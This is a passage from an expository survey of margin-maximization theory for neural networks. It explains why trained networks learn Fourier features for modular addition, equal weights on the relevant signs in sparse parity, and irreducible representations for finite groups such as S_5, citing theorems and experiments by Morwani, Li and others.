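where $\omega_i$ collects the $3p$ weights of neuron $i$ and $\|\omega_i\|$ is its ordinary norm. The normalized margin is then $q_{\min}/\|\theta\|_{2,3}^3$. The exponent 3 matches the degree of the network. Suppose eight copies of half the size replace one neuron. Each copy contributes an eighth of the original output, so the network computes the same function, and the sum of the cubed norms also stays the same. The sum of the squared norms doubles. Ordinary weight decay on this network would therefore favour a few large neurons, and the $L_{2,3}$ norm removes that preference.

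*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this norm non-standard, and it does differ from the norm that weight decay penalizes in most experiments. For a two-layer ReLU network, which is homogeneous of degree 2, the same rule gives the ordinary $L^2$ norm.

### Why vanishing weight decay selects the largest margin

The theorem mentioned at the start links the minimum of the penalized loss to the maximum margin. *Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) proved it for any norm, with any positive power of that norm as the penalty, and for any homogeneous network that is continuous in its weights and can separate the data.

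A rough calculation shows the mechanism. Let $N = \|\theta\|^L$, and use $\lambda N$ as the penalty. Weights whose direction has normalized margin $\gamma$ have a raw margin of $\gamma N$, so the loss plus penalty is about $e^{-\gamma N} + \lambda N$. The best choice of $N$ brings this down to

$$\frac{\lambda}{\gamma}\Big(1 + \log\frac{\gamma}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 10^{-4}$, the lowest regularized loss is 0.0043 for a direction with margin 0.2 and 0.0079 for one with margin 0.1, because a direction with a larger margin needs less norm to reach the same unregularized loss. This calculation ignores how many examples have the smallest margin. That number can matter at a finite $\lambda$, but its influence vanishes as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

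Wei and colleagues also proved that gradient descent with a little added noise finds this minimum in two-layer networks of infinite width, but their proof only covers neurons of degree 2, which excludes the quadratic network. In one problem they studied, the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates and the other coordinates are random signs. The minimizer of the penalized loss needs on the order of $d$ examples to generalize, while any predictor based on the network's NTK needs on the order of $d^2$.

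### A game between weights and data

Since the KKT conditions cannot single out the largest margin, Morwani and colleagues treat the margin as a game instead. One player picks weights of norm at most 1. The other picks a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the pairs $(a,b)$ and tries to make the expected margin small. Against fixed weights, the best the second player can do is to put all the probability on the pairs with the smallest margin. The value of the game is therefore the maximum margin:

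$$\gamma^* = \max_{\|\theta\|\le 1}\ \min_{a,b}\ q(\theta; a,b) = \max_{\|\theta\|\le 1}\ \min_{\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[q(\theta; a,b)\big].$$

Suppose someone guesses weights $\theta^*$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}^*$ such that neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Such a certificate pair proves that $\theta^*$ has the largest margin, because for any other weights $\theta$ of norm at most 1,

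$$\min_{a,b} q(\theta; a,b) \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}[q(\theta; a,b)] \ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}^*}[q(\theta^*; a,b)] \ =\ \min_{a,b} q(\theta^*; a,b).$$

A network's average margin is never below its minimum margin. Under $\mathcal{D}^*$, $\theta^*$ has the largest average margin, and $\mathcal{D}^*$ puts probability only on pairs where $\theta^*$ has its smallest margin.

For example, suppose a network has only three possible settings, whose margins on two examples are $(3, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$. If both examples have probability one half, each setting has an average margin of 2, so none can have a smallest margin above 2. The setting $(2, 2)$ reaches this limit, so it is optimal.

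A certificate pair need not exist for every network and dataset. In modular addition, no input pair $(a,b)$ plays a special role in the table, so Morwani and colleagues guess that $\mathcal{D}^*$ gives all $p^2$ input pairs the same probability. This is why their theorem takes the full table as training data. The guess works only if $\theta^*$ has the same margin on every input pair.

The pair also constrains every other maximum-margin network. Any network with margin $\gamma^*$ has an expected margin of at least $\gamma^*$ under $\mathcal{D}^*$, and no network can have a larger one. Every maximum-margin network is therefore a best response to $\mathcal{D}^*$, so finding all the best responses limits what such a network can look like.

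### Averaging over the wrong answers

The margin subtracts the highest wrong score, and that maximum depends on all neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace it by the average of the wrong scores:

$$\tilde q(\theta; a,b) = f(\theta;a,b)[a+b] - \frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{c \ne a+b} f(\theta;a,b)[c].$$

$a+b$ means the sum mod $p$. If the correct answer scores 5 and the wrong ones score 3, 1 and $-1$, the margin is 2 and the averaged margin is 4. The averaged margin is never smaller than the margin, and the two are equal exactly when all the wrong answers have the same score.

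If some weights $\theta^*$ maximize the expected averaged margin, and all the wrong answers tie under $\theta^*$, then $\theta^*$ also maximizes the original expected margin. Any weights with a larger expected margin would also have a larger expected averaged margin, which contradicts $\theta^*$ having the largest.

### Reducing the network to one neuron

The averaged margin is a sum over neurons, because each neuron simply adds its own contribution to every score. Let $\Gamma$ be the largest expected averaged margin that a single neuron of norm 1 can have. Since each neuron has degree 3, a neuron of norm $\|\omega_i\|$ contributes at most $\Gamma\|\omega_i\|^3$, and so

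$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde q(\theta; a,b)\big] \ \le\ \Gamma \sum_i \|\omega_i\|^3 = \Gamma\,\|\theta\|_{2,3}^3 .$$

A network of $L_{2,3}$ norm 1 thus cannot have a larger average margin than the best single neuron. It matches that neuron's margin only if every neuron with nonzero weights is a scaled copy of some optimal neuron. The norm can be divided among the optimal neurons in any proportion, which the proof uses later.

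Under the ordinary $L^2$ norm this freedom disappears. For a fixed sum of squared norms, the sum of cubed norms is largest when one neuron has all the norm. But one neuron cannot add, because its factor $(u_a+v_b)^2$ is never negative. Whenever that factor is nonzero, the highest score goes to the answer with the largest $w_c$, whatever $a$ and $b$ are. The best response to the uniform distribution would therefore be a network that cannot add, and no certificate pair of this form would exist.

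### The expected margin of one neuron

Adding a constant to every entry of $w$ raises all scores equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so an optimal $w$ has average zero. One neuron's scores for the $p$ answers then sum to zero for any pair, so the average wrong score is $-\frac{1}{p-1}$ times the correct score, and the averaged margin is $\frac{p}{p-1}$ times the correct score.

It remains to average the correct score, $(u_a+v_b)^2 w_{a+b}$, over all pairs. The term $u_a^2 w_{a+b}$ averages to zero, because for a fixed $a$ the sum $a+b$ takes every value once as $b$ varies. The term with $v_b^2$ disappears in the same way. The cross term gives

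$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde q] = \frac{2p}{p-1}\ \mathbb{E}_{a,b}\big[u_a v_b w_{a+b}\big].$$

The discrete Fourier transform turns this average into a simple sum. It describes a vector with $p$ entries as a combination of waves:

$$\hat u(j) = \sum_{a=0}^{p-1} u_a\, e^{-2\pi i ja/p}, \qquad u_a = \frac1p\sum_{j=0}^{p-1} \hat u(j)\, e^{2\pi i ja/p}.$$

The size of $\hat u(j)$ is the strength of the wave with frequency $j$, and its angle is the phase. If one multiplies a wave of frequency $j$ from $u$, one of frequency $k$ from $v$ and one of frequency $\ell$ from $w$, the product depends on $a$ through $(j+\ell)a$ and on $b$ through $(k+\ell)b$. Averaging over all $a$ and $b$ gives zero unless $j = k = -\ell$, so only matching frequencies survive:

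$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde q] = \frac{2}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{p-1}\hat w(-j)\,\hat u(j)\,\hat v(j).$$

For real weights, $\hat u(-j)$ is the mirror image (complex conjugate) of $\hat u(j)$, so the terms for $j$ and $-j$ combine. Let $P_j$ be the product of the three strengths at frequency $j$, and let $\Delta_j$ be the phase of $u$ plus the phase of $v$ minus the phase of $w$ at that frequency. The expected margin becomes

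$$\frac{4}{p^2(p-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{(p-1)/2} P_j\cos\Delta_j .$$

Phases do not affect the norm of the weights, so the optimum has $\Delta_j = 0$ wherever the strengths are nonzero, which makes the cosine 1. The phases of $u$ and $v$ then add up to the phase of $w$.

### Why one frequency is best

The norm limits the strengths. A neuron of norm 1 has $\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2+\|w\|^2 = 1$, and with the transform defined as above, the squared strengths then sum to $p$:

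$$\sum_{j}\big(|\hat u(j)|^2+|\hat v(j)|^2+|\hat w(j)|^2\big) = p .$$

The proof sketch in the main text of Morwani and colleagues' paper gives this limit as 1, but the full proof in the appendix uses $p$, and only $p$ produces the margin in the theorem.

For a given total squared strength at one frequency, the product of the three strengths is largest when they are equal. If frequency $j$ and its mirror image $-j$ each have total squared strength $s_j$, that product is $(s_j/3)^{3/2}$. It remains to maximize the sum of $s_j^{3/2}$ with the total of the $s_j$ fixed at $p/2$. Because $s_j^{3/2}$ grows faster than proportionally, the sum is largest when one frequency and its mirror image receive everything. Splitting the total equally between two such pairs gives only $2\times(1/2)^{3/2} \approx 0.71$ times as much.

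This preference comes from multiplying three strengths. With two factors, the best product at a frequency would be proportional to $s_j$, so spreading the norm over many frequencies would not reduce the total.

For $p = 71$, the total squared strength is 71. A neuron with a single frequency $\zeta$ (zeta) has 35.5 at $\zeta$ and 35.5 at $-\zeta$. An equal split among $u$, $v$ and $w$ gives each a squared strength of 11.83 and a strength of 3.44. The product of the three is 40.7, and multiplying by $4/(70\times 71^2)$ gives an expected margin of about $4.6\times10^{-4}$. In general the optimum is

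$$\Gamma = \frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\Big(\frac p6\Big)^{3/2} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)} .$$

Other ways to spend the same norm do worse:

| Neuron of norm 1, $p=71$ | Expected margin |
|---|---|
| One frequency, equal split among $u$, $v$ and $w$ | $4.6\times10^{-4}$ |
| One frequency, half the squared norm in $w$, a quarter each in $u$ and $v$ | $4.2\times10^{-4}$ |
| Two frequencies in equal shares | $3.3\times10^{-4}$ |
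| All 35 frequencies in equal shares | $0.78\times10^{-4}$ |
| $u$ with one frequency and $v$ with another | 0 |

In terms of its weights, the optimal neuron has $u_a = \sqrt{2/(3p)}\,\cos(2\pi\zeta a/p + \theta_u)$, and $v$ and $w$ have the same form with their own phases. At $p=71$ the amplitude of these waves is 0.097. All three weight vectors are Fourier features with the same frequency $\zeta$.

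### Combining neurons so that every pair has the same margin

Optimal neurons must now form a network that gives every input pair $(a,b)$ the same margin and all the wrong answers the same score. Morwani and colleagues build one from groups of eight neurons, one group per frequency $\zeta$. Each group has to produce $\cos_\zeta(a+b-c)$, where $\cos_\zeta(x)$ means $\cos(2\pi\zeta x/p)$ and $\sin_\zeta(x)$ is defined similarly. The addition formulas for sine and cosine first separate $c$ from the sum:

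$$\cos_\zeta(a+b-c) = \cos_\zeta(c)\,\cos_\zeta(a+b) + \sin_\zeta(c)\,\sin_\zeta(a+b).$$

The same formulas turn $\cos_\zeta(a+b)$ into a difference of two products and $\sin_\zeta(a+b)$ into a sum of two. Multiplying out therefore gives four products, each with one wave in $a$, one in $b$ and one in $c$.

Two neurons produce each of the four products. For the one with three cosines,

$$\big(\cos_\zeta(a)+\cos_\zeta(b)\big)^2\cos_\zeta(c) - \big(\cos_\zeta(a)-\cos_\zeta(b)\big)^2\cos_\zeta(c) = 4\cos_\zeta(a)\cos_\zeta(b)\cos_\zeta(c).$$

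The subtraction removes the squares. Both neurons obey the phase rule, with phases $(0,0,0)$ and $(0,\pi,\pi)$ for $u$, $v$ and $w$.

By the identity for one frequency, a single group gets every pair right. For $p=71$ and total norm 1, its expected averaged margin is also the optimal $4.6\times10^{-4}$. But the wrong answers don't all score the same, and the highest-scoring one has a cosine of 0.996, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The actual margin is therefore only about $1.8\times10^{-6}$, roughly 260 times smaller than the averaged margin.

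Adding the groups for the other frequencies leaves the averaged margin at its optimum and evens out the wrong scores. With all $(p-1)/2$ frequencies at equal strength, the scores are proportional to

$$\sum_{\zeta=1}^{(p-1)/2}\cos_\zeta(a+b-c) = \begin{cases}\frac{p-1}{2} & \text{if } c \equiv a+b\\[2pt] -\frac12 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Morwani and colleagues' appendix gives 0 instead of $-\frac12$ for the wrong answers. The error doesn't affect the proof, which only requires the wrong answers to tie, but the value $-\frac12$ is needed for the margin to equal $\Gamma$. Every pair has the same margin, so no distribution over pairs gives a lower expected margin than the uniform one. This completes the certificate pair, so $\gamma^* = \Gamma$. The network has eight neurons for each of $(p-1)/2$ frequencies, or $4(p-1)$ in total, which is 280 for $p=71$.

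### What the theorem states

Theorem 7 of Morwani and colleagues concerns the quadratic network above with at least $4(p-1)$ neurons, for a prime $p>2$ and all $p^2$ pairs as data. Its maximum $L_{2,3}$ margin is

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}}\cdot\frac{1}{p^{1/2}(p-1)},$$

and any network that reaches this margin satisfies two conditions:

1. For each neuron there are a scaling constant $\kappa$ and a frequency $\zeta$ between 1 and $\frac{p-1}{2}$ such that $u_a = \kappa\cos(\theta_u + 2\pi\zeta a/p)$, $v_b = \kappa\cos(\theta_v + 2\pi\zeta b/p)$ and $w_c = \kappa\cos(\theta_w + 2\pi\zeta c/p)$, with $\theta_u+\theta_v = \theta_w$.
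2. At least one neuron uses each of the $\frac{p-1}{2}$ frequencies.

The cosine form follows because every maximum-margin network consists of optimal neurons. The network must also contain every frequency. In a maximum-margin network every pair has margin $\gamma^*$ and all wrong answers tie, so the scores must equal $\gamma^*$ for the correct answer and 0 for the others, plus a number that depends on $a$ and $b$ but not on $c$. A function that is nonzero only where $c\equiv a+b$ contains every frequency in equal strength, while a neuron of frequency $\zeta$ contributes only to the part with frequency $\zeta$. If any frequency had no neuron, the wrong answers could not all tie. The same calculation shows that the cubed norms of the neurons must have the same sum at each frequency.

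The theorem also does not fix how many neurons share a frequency, or the individual phases beyond the rule that they add up. It does not cover networks with fewer than $4(p-1)$ neurons, which are too narrow for the construction, and widening a network beyond that point does not increase the margin. The theorem requires every frequency to appear, but the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used only five of 56. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise reports that transformers use far fewer frequencies than networks with one hidden layer.

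Later work, such as *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), takes the cosine network of Theorem 7 as the exact solution for quadratic activations.

### A lookup table also fits

Fitting the table does not require cosines. Morwani and colleagues give a network with $2p^2$ neurons that stores each pair separately. For the pair $(a,b)$ it has two neurons. Both have a $u$ that is 1 at position $a$ and 0 elsewhere. One has $v=1$ at position $b$ and $w=\frac14$ at the correct answer, and the other has $v=-1$ and $w=-\frac14$ in the same places. For the input $(a,b)$, the two neurons together contribute

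$$\tfrac14(1+1)^2 - \tfrac14(1-1)^2 = 1$$

to the correct score. If the input shares only $a$ with the stored pair, they contribute $\frac14-\frac14=0$. The network would store any other table equally well, including a random one.

A vector with a single nonzero entry has the same strength at every frequency, so this lookup table is as far from Fourier sparsity as possible. With the norm divided optimally within each neuron, its normalized margin is $2/(3\sqrt3\,p^2)$. The maximum is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{p/2}$. For $p=71$, the lookup table's margin is $7.6\times10^{-5}$, about a sixth of the maximum. To give every pair a raw margin of 10, the lookup table needs $\|\theta\|_{2,3}^3$ of about 131,000, while the cosine network needs about 21,700. A small penalty on the norm therefore favours the cosine network.

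Morwani and colleagues go further and state that training does not reach solutions like the lookup table because those solutions have a smaller margin. Experiments have to determine whether gradient descent reaches the minimum of the penalized loss.

### Training on addition mod 71

Morwani and colleagues trained networks with 500 neurons on addition mod 71 by gradient descent for 40,000 steps, with a penalty strength of $10^{-4}$. They doubled the learning rate every 1,000 steps until step 10,000, raising it from 0.05 to 51.2 to offset the shrinking gradients.

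The quadratic network with the $L_{2,3}$ penalty behaved as the theorem predicts. Its normalized margin rose to the theoretical maximum. The share of the power (the squared strength) of a neuron's $u$ vector that belongs to its strongest frequency measures how close the neuron is to a pure cosine. This share varied randomly across neurons at the start of training and was almost exactly 1 for all of them at the end. The neurons were spread almost evenly over all 35 frequencies. This is good evidence that, at least here, gradient descent finds the global optimum rather than a poor KKT point.

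They also trained a ReLU network with the ordinary $L^2$ penalty, a case the theorem does not cover. Its neurons again spread almost evenly over all the frequencies, but the share of each neuron's power in its strongest frequency clustered around 0.9, so the weights were nearly, but not exactly, single cosines.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that cosine weights with random phases that obey the same rule, $\theta_u+\theta_v=\theta_w$, also solve modular addition with ReLU units, with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks whose weights follow square waves, which jump between two values. A square wave has about 81% of its power in its main frequency and the rest in multiples of it. Morwani and colleagues measured 0.9, which lies between the values for a square wave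 and a pure cosine. Neither proof concerns the margin-maximizing weights, so the exact maximum-margin shape for ReLU units remains open in this line of work.

He and colleagues found cleaner cosines in 512-neuron ReLU networks trained with AdamW on all pairs mod 23. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. In their network $a$ and $b$ share the same input weights, so $\theta_u$ and $\theta_v$ are equal and the phase rule becomes $\theta_w = 2\theta_u$, which the trained neurons followed closely.

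These networks may also learn cosines for reasons that have little to do with the margin. He et al. prove that when squared units are trained by gradient flow from small starting weights, the frequency that starts with the greatest strength and the best-aligned phases in a neuron grows exponentially faster than the others and takes over the neuron early in training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a quadratic network trained on shifted copies of a pattern made of three waves of different strengths learned the strongest wave first. Theorem 7 determines which weights are optimal, while these analyses describe how training first moves towards them. A neuron can settle on one frequency long before the margin comes near its maximum.

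## Parities, finite groups and sums of several numbers

Sparse parities, finite groups and sums of several numbers have a symmetry like that of the addition table, so the certificate-pair method can again start from a uniform distribution over all inputs and find the maximum-margin weights. For groups, the method requires an extra condition that some groups don't meet.

### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input $x$ is a list of $n$ signs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The learner is not told which $k$ signs matter. For $k=4$, three of the relevant signs give no information about the label, since the fourth can still flip it.

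Morwani and colleagues study this task with the network

$$f(\theta; x) = \sum_{i=1}^m (u_i\cdot x)^k\, w_i ,$$

where $u_i$ has one weight per input sign and $w_i$ has one weight for each of the two labels. The network has degree $k+1$, so the norm that defines the margin is $L_{2,k+1}$ instead of $L_{2,3}$. With only two labels there is a single wrong answer, so the proof can skip the averaging over wrong answers.

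Let $\beta$ be the strength with which a neuron's output weights favour the label $+1$ over $-1$, so that $w = (\beta, -\beta)/\sqrt2$, and let $S$ be the set of relevant positions. Averaged over all $2^n$ inputs, the neuron's margin is

$$\sqrt2\,\beta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[(u\cdot x)^k\prod_{j\in S}x_j\Big] = \sqrt2\; k!\;\beta\prod_{j\in S}u_j .$$

Expanding the power gives products of $k$ input signs. The average of such a product times the label is zero unless the product contains every relevant sign exactly once, which happens in $k!$ orders.

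Weight on an irrelevant sign therefore adds to the norm but not to the expected margin. The remaining product has $k+1$ factors, and for a neuron of norm 1 it is largest when they all have size $1/\sqrt{k+1}$. For $k=4$, a neuron with a tenth of its squared norm on irrelevant signs falls at least 23% short of the largest possible expected margin.

Theorem 8 of Morwani and colleagues states that with at least $2^{k-1}$ neurons the maximum margin is

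$$\gamma^* = k!\,\sqrt{2\,(k+1)^{-(k+1)}},$$

which is about 0.61 for $k=4$. In any network with this margin, every neuron with nonzero input weights has weights of equal size on the $k$ relevant signs and zero on all others. That common size equals $\|w\|$, and the sign of $\beta$ matches the product of the signs of the relevant input weights.

For $k=4$, each neuron always favours the same label, because a fourth power is never negative. The network in the proof has eight neurons, one for each pattern of four signs, counting a pattern and its opposite as one. If the input weights are $\pm1$, then for any input one neuron matches the relevant signs up to an overall sign and contributes $4^4 = 256$ towards the correct label. Four neurons contribute $2^4 = 16$ each towards the wrong label, and the other three contribute 0. The correct label therefore leads by the same amount on every input,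 as the certificate pair requires.

Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons on the case $n=10$, $k=4$, using gradient descent for 30,000 steps and an $L_{2,5}$ penalty of strength $10^{-3}$. The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum, and the neurons with the largest norms had the predicted weights.

In 2022, Bronstein and co-workers had already used a margin argument to identify features in another logical task. They showed that in a ReLU network with fixed output weights, the maximum-margin neurons line up with the clauses of a simple logical formula, an "or" of several "ands" that share no variables. They proved this by modifying any network without that structure to obtain a larger margin.

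### Writing group elements as matrices

A group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form the group $S_3$: doing nothing, two rotations (by 120° and 240°) and three reflections. Each symmetry rearranges the three corners, so $S_3$ is also the group of all permutations of three objects. Addition mod $p$ is also a group, equivalent to rotating a circle in steps of $360°/p$. In $S_3$ the order matters, since a rotation followed by a reflection gives a different result from the same two operations in reverse order.

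The learning task is to predict the product $ab$ from $a$ and $b$, as in a multiplication table. A representation turns this task into matrix multiplication. It assigns a matrix $R(g)$ to each element $g$ such that $R(ab) = R(a)R(b)$. A representation is irreducible if one cannot split it into smaller ones. $S_3$ has three irreducible representations. The trivial one assigns the number 1 to everything, and the sign representation assigns $-1$ to reflections and 1 to the rest. The standard one uses the $2\times2$ matrices that move the triangle in the plane. For the rotation by 120° and for one of the reflections, these are

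$$\begin{pmatrix}-\frac12 & -\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\\[2pt] \frac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\frac12\end{pmatrix}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The character $\chi_R(g)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries of $R(g)$. It is the same for all elements of a conjugacy class, a set of operations of the same kind, such as the three reflections.

| Representation of $S_3$ | Dimension | Identity | Rotations | Reflections |
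|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

A network can use a representation by giving each answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(R(a)R(b)R(c)^{-1}\big) = \chi_R(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. For $c = ab$, the product $abc^{-1}$ is the identity, which has the largest character. With the standard representation of $S_3$, the correct answer scores 2, two wrong answers score $-1$ and three score 0. For addition mod $p$, the representation that rotates the plane by $2\pi k/p$ per unit gives the score $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$. The cosines in networks for modular addition are therefore a special case of this method.

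Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found the method in ReLU networks and transformers trained on seven groups, including $S_5$, the group of the 120 permutations of five objects. Their main network on $S_5$ first fitted the training pairs and generalized much later. Of its 128 hidden units, 119 used the four-dimensional standard representation, 7 used the sign representation, and 2 were always off. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and keeping only that part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%.

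### The theorem for finite groups

Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues derives this structure from margin maximization, for the same quadratic network and $L_{2,3}$ norm as in modular addition, with all pairs as data. It uses the entries of the representation matrices in place of waves. Each position in a representation's matrices gives a list with one number per group element. For $S_3$ there are $1+1+4=6$ such lists, and they are orthogonal, so any weight vector is a combination of them.

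The theorem covers groups whose irreducible representations all consist of real matrices, even when complex numbers are allowed. Addition mod $p$ is not such a group for odd $p$ and needs its own theorem. Let $d_R$ be the dimension of representation $R$ and $|G|$ the number of elements. If the network has at least $2\sum_R d_R^3$ neurons and the group satisfies a condition on its characters, the maximum margin is

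$$\gamma^* = \frac{2}{3\sqrt{3|G|}}\cdot\frac{1}{\sum_R d_R^{2.5}},$$

where the sums leave out the trivial representation. In every network with this margin, each neuron uses a single nontrivial irreducible representation for all three of its weight vectors, and every nontrivial irreducible representation appears in at least one neuron.

The condition arises from averaging over wrong answers. For modular addition, the proof gives all wrong answers equal weight. With equal weights here, the best single neurons would use only the sign representation, which cannot distinguish one rotation from another. Morwani and colleagues therefore choose weights that make the best neurons of all nontrivial representations equally good. On $S_3$, each wrong answer gets a weight of 0.275 if it differs from the correct one by a rotation and 0.150 if it differs by a reflection.

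Such weights cannot be negative. For every conjugacy class $C$ other than the identity, the proof therefore needs

$$\sum_R d_R^{1.5}\,\chi_R(C) < 0 .$$

This sum would always be $-1$ if it used $d_R$ instead of $d_R^{1.5}$. The larger exponent gives more weight to large representations, which can make the sum positive. For $S_3$, the sum is $-1.83$ for rotations and $-1$ for reflections. The condition holds only narrowly for $S_5$, where the sum is $-0.30$ for permutations that move all five objects in one cycle. It fails for $S_6$, where the sum is $+11$ for permutations that cycle five objects and fix the sixth.

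When the condition fails, each neuron of a maximum-margin network still uses one representation, but only some representations appear. Only wrong answers in some conjugacy classes now tie for the highest wrong score. To find the solution, one selects equal numbers of representations and classes, then solves two sets of linear equations, one for the weights on wrong answers and one for the strengths of the representations. Morwani and colleagues list the inequalities a valid selection must satisfy, but they do not prove that every group has a valid selection.

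### Networks trained on permutations of five objects

To test Theorem 9, Morwani and colleagues trained a network of 2,000 quadratic neurons on $S_5$ for 75,000 steps, with an $L_{2,3}$ penalty of strength $10^{-5}$. The theorem requires at least 1,190 neurons. The normalized margin approached the predicted maximum of about $1.3\times10^{-4}$, and by the end of training each neuron was concentrated in a single representation. Larger representations had more neurons, as in the network built for the proof, which uses 2 neurons for the sign representation and 432 for the six-dimensional one. Smaller networks trained on $S_3$ and $S_4$ gave the same results.

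The networks of Chughtai and colleagues match the theorem's first conclusion, since their neurons fall into separate groups by representation, but not its second. Across 50 random seeds on $S_5$, the networks most often learned just two representations, typically sign and standard, and none learned the six-dimensional one. These networks fall outside the theorem's assumptions because they had ReLU units and ordinary weight decay, and the main one had far fewer than 1,190 neurons.

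The characters also show how much margin a quadratic network on $S_5$ gives up by leaving representations out. With a single representation of dimension $d$, the best normalized margin is

$$\frac{2}{3\sqrt3\,|G|^{3/2}}\cdot\frac{d-\chi_{\max}}{d^{3/2}},$$

where $\chi_{\max}$ is its largest character apart from the identity's.

| Representations in the network | Share of the maximum margin |
|---|---|
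| Sign alone | 0 |
| Standard alone (dimension 4) | 55% |
| Six-dimensional alone | 75% |
| Sign and standard | 78% |
| Either five-dimensional one alone | 79% |
| Standard times sign alone (dimension 4) | 83% |
| All six nontrivial ones | 100% |

Standard times sign multiplies each standard matrix by the sign of its permutation. On its own it gives a larger margin than the pair of representations that the ReLU networks usually learned. Chughtai and colleagues note that it performs better than the standard representation at a fixed weight norm, yet their networks learned it less often. If the final margin alone decided the outcome, they should have learned it more often. The order of learning may explain part of this discrepancy. In their main run, the network learned the sign representation around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. Sign is easy to learn but generalizes poorly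 by itself. Adding it to a network that uses the standard representation raises the margin from 55% to 78% of the maximum, but adding it to one that uses standard times sign does not raise the margin. These percentages are for quadratic units and may differ for ReLU units.

### Sums of k numbers

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result on modular addition to sums of $k$ numbers mod $p$. A neuron now has one input vector per number and raises their sum to the power $k$:

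$$f(\theta; a_1,\dots,a_k)[c] = \sum_{i=1}^m \big(u_{i,1}(a_1)+\dots+u_{i,k}(a_k)\big)^k\, w_i(c).$$

With all $p^k$ inputs as data and at least $2^{2k-1}\cdot\frac{p-1}{2}$ neurons, the largest possible $L_{2,k+1}$ margin equals

$$\frac{k!}{p-1}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{(2k+2)^{k+1}\;p^{\,k-1}}} .$$

In a network with this margin, each neuron's $k+1$ weight vectors are cosines of a single frequency, and the input phases add up to the output phase. Every frequency from 1 to $\frac{p-1}{2}$ appears in some neuron. For $k=2$, the margin and width match those in the theorem of Morwani and colleagues.

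The preference for a single frequency grows with $k$, because a neuron's expected margin contains a product of $k+1$ strengths for each frequency. A neuron that splits its norm equally between two frequencies keeps 71% of the optimal margin for $k=2$ but only 35% for $k=4$.

The required width grows by a factor of four with each additional number. The cosine of $a_1+\dots+a_k-c$ expands into $2^k$ products of sines and cosines. Each product needs $2^{k-1}$ neurons because, as in sparse parity, the unwanted terms of a $k$-th power cancel only over many sign patterns. Li and colleagues note that their width bound may not be the smallest possible.

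Li and colleagues tested the theorem with $k=4$ and $p=47$, where it requires $128\times23 = 2{,}944$ neurons, and used that many. They trained the network on half of the $47^4$ inputs, about 2.4 million. After training, nearly every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. Tests with three numbers mod 97 and five numbers mod 23 gave similar results. The evidence comes from the form of the weights, as they do not compare the networks' margins with the theoretical maximum.

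They also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on sums of three, four and five numbers. Attention uses a matrix that compares pairs of tokens to determine how strongly each position in the input draws on the others. In the trained networks, these matrices formed two-dimensional cosine waves. This shows that periodic features also arise in attention, but not that they maximize a margin. The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and polynomial units. Attention uses a softmax, so multiplying all the weights by a constant changes more than the scale of the output, and the normalized margin for homogeneous networks does not apply directly.

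In a further experiment with two-layer transformers, the gap between fitting and generalizing shrank as $k$ rose from 2 to 5. Li and colleagues suggest that, at a fixed width, the harder task forces the network out of the kernel regime sooner or prevents it from fitting the data there at all. But they also lowered $p$ from 97 to 5 to keep the datasets roughly equal in size, which sharply reduced the number of possible answers. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes, and they acknowledge that their theorem does not fully explain the result.

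## From a large training margin to correct answers on unseen pairs

The Fourier theorem of Morwani and colleagues assumes that the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs, but a network that groks is trained on only some of them. The proof doesn't work for a partial training set, because waves of different frequencies no longer average to exactly zero over the training pairs.

The conclusion can also fail. A lookup table that stores only the $n$ training pairs spreads its norm over fewer pairs than one that stores the full table, so its normalized $L_{2,3}$ margin rises to $2/(3\sqrt3\,n)$. The cosine network has the same margin on every pair, so its margin on a subset is the same as on the full table. For $p=97$, the two networks' margins are equal at about 1,340 pairs, or 14% of the table. With fewer pairs, and enough neurons to store them, memorizing gives the larger margin. The run on addition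 mod 97 used 3,764 pairs, and at that size the cosine network's margin is 2.8 times the lookup table's, though some other network might have a larger margin than both.

The margin account therefore needs a separate argument that a large margin on some pairs implies correct answers on the rest. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proposed one in a 2023 workshop paper, *Grokking modular arithmetic can be explained by margin maximization*, along with what they believed was the first bound for this task that needs fewer than on the order of $p^2$ pairs. They developed the argument in the 2024 paper that also contains the kernel lower bounds. Some network with small weights adds every pair correctly, so the largest possible margin on any training set is at least that network's margin. Any network with a margin that large on a random training set gets most other pairs right.

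### The bound for classification

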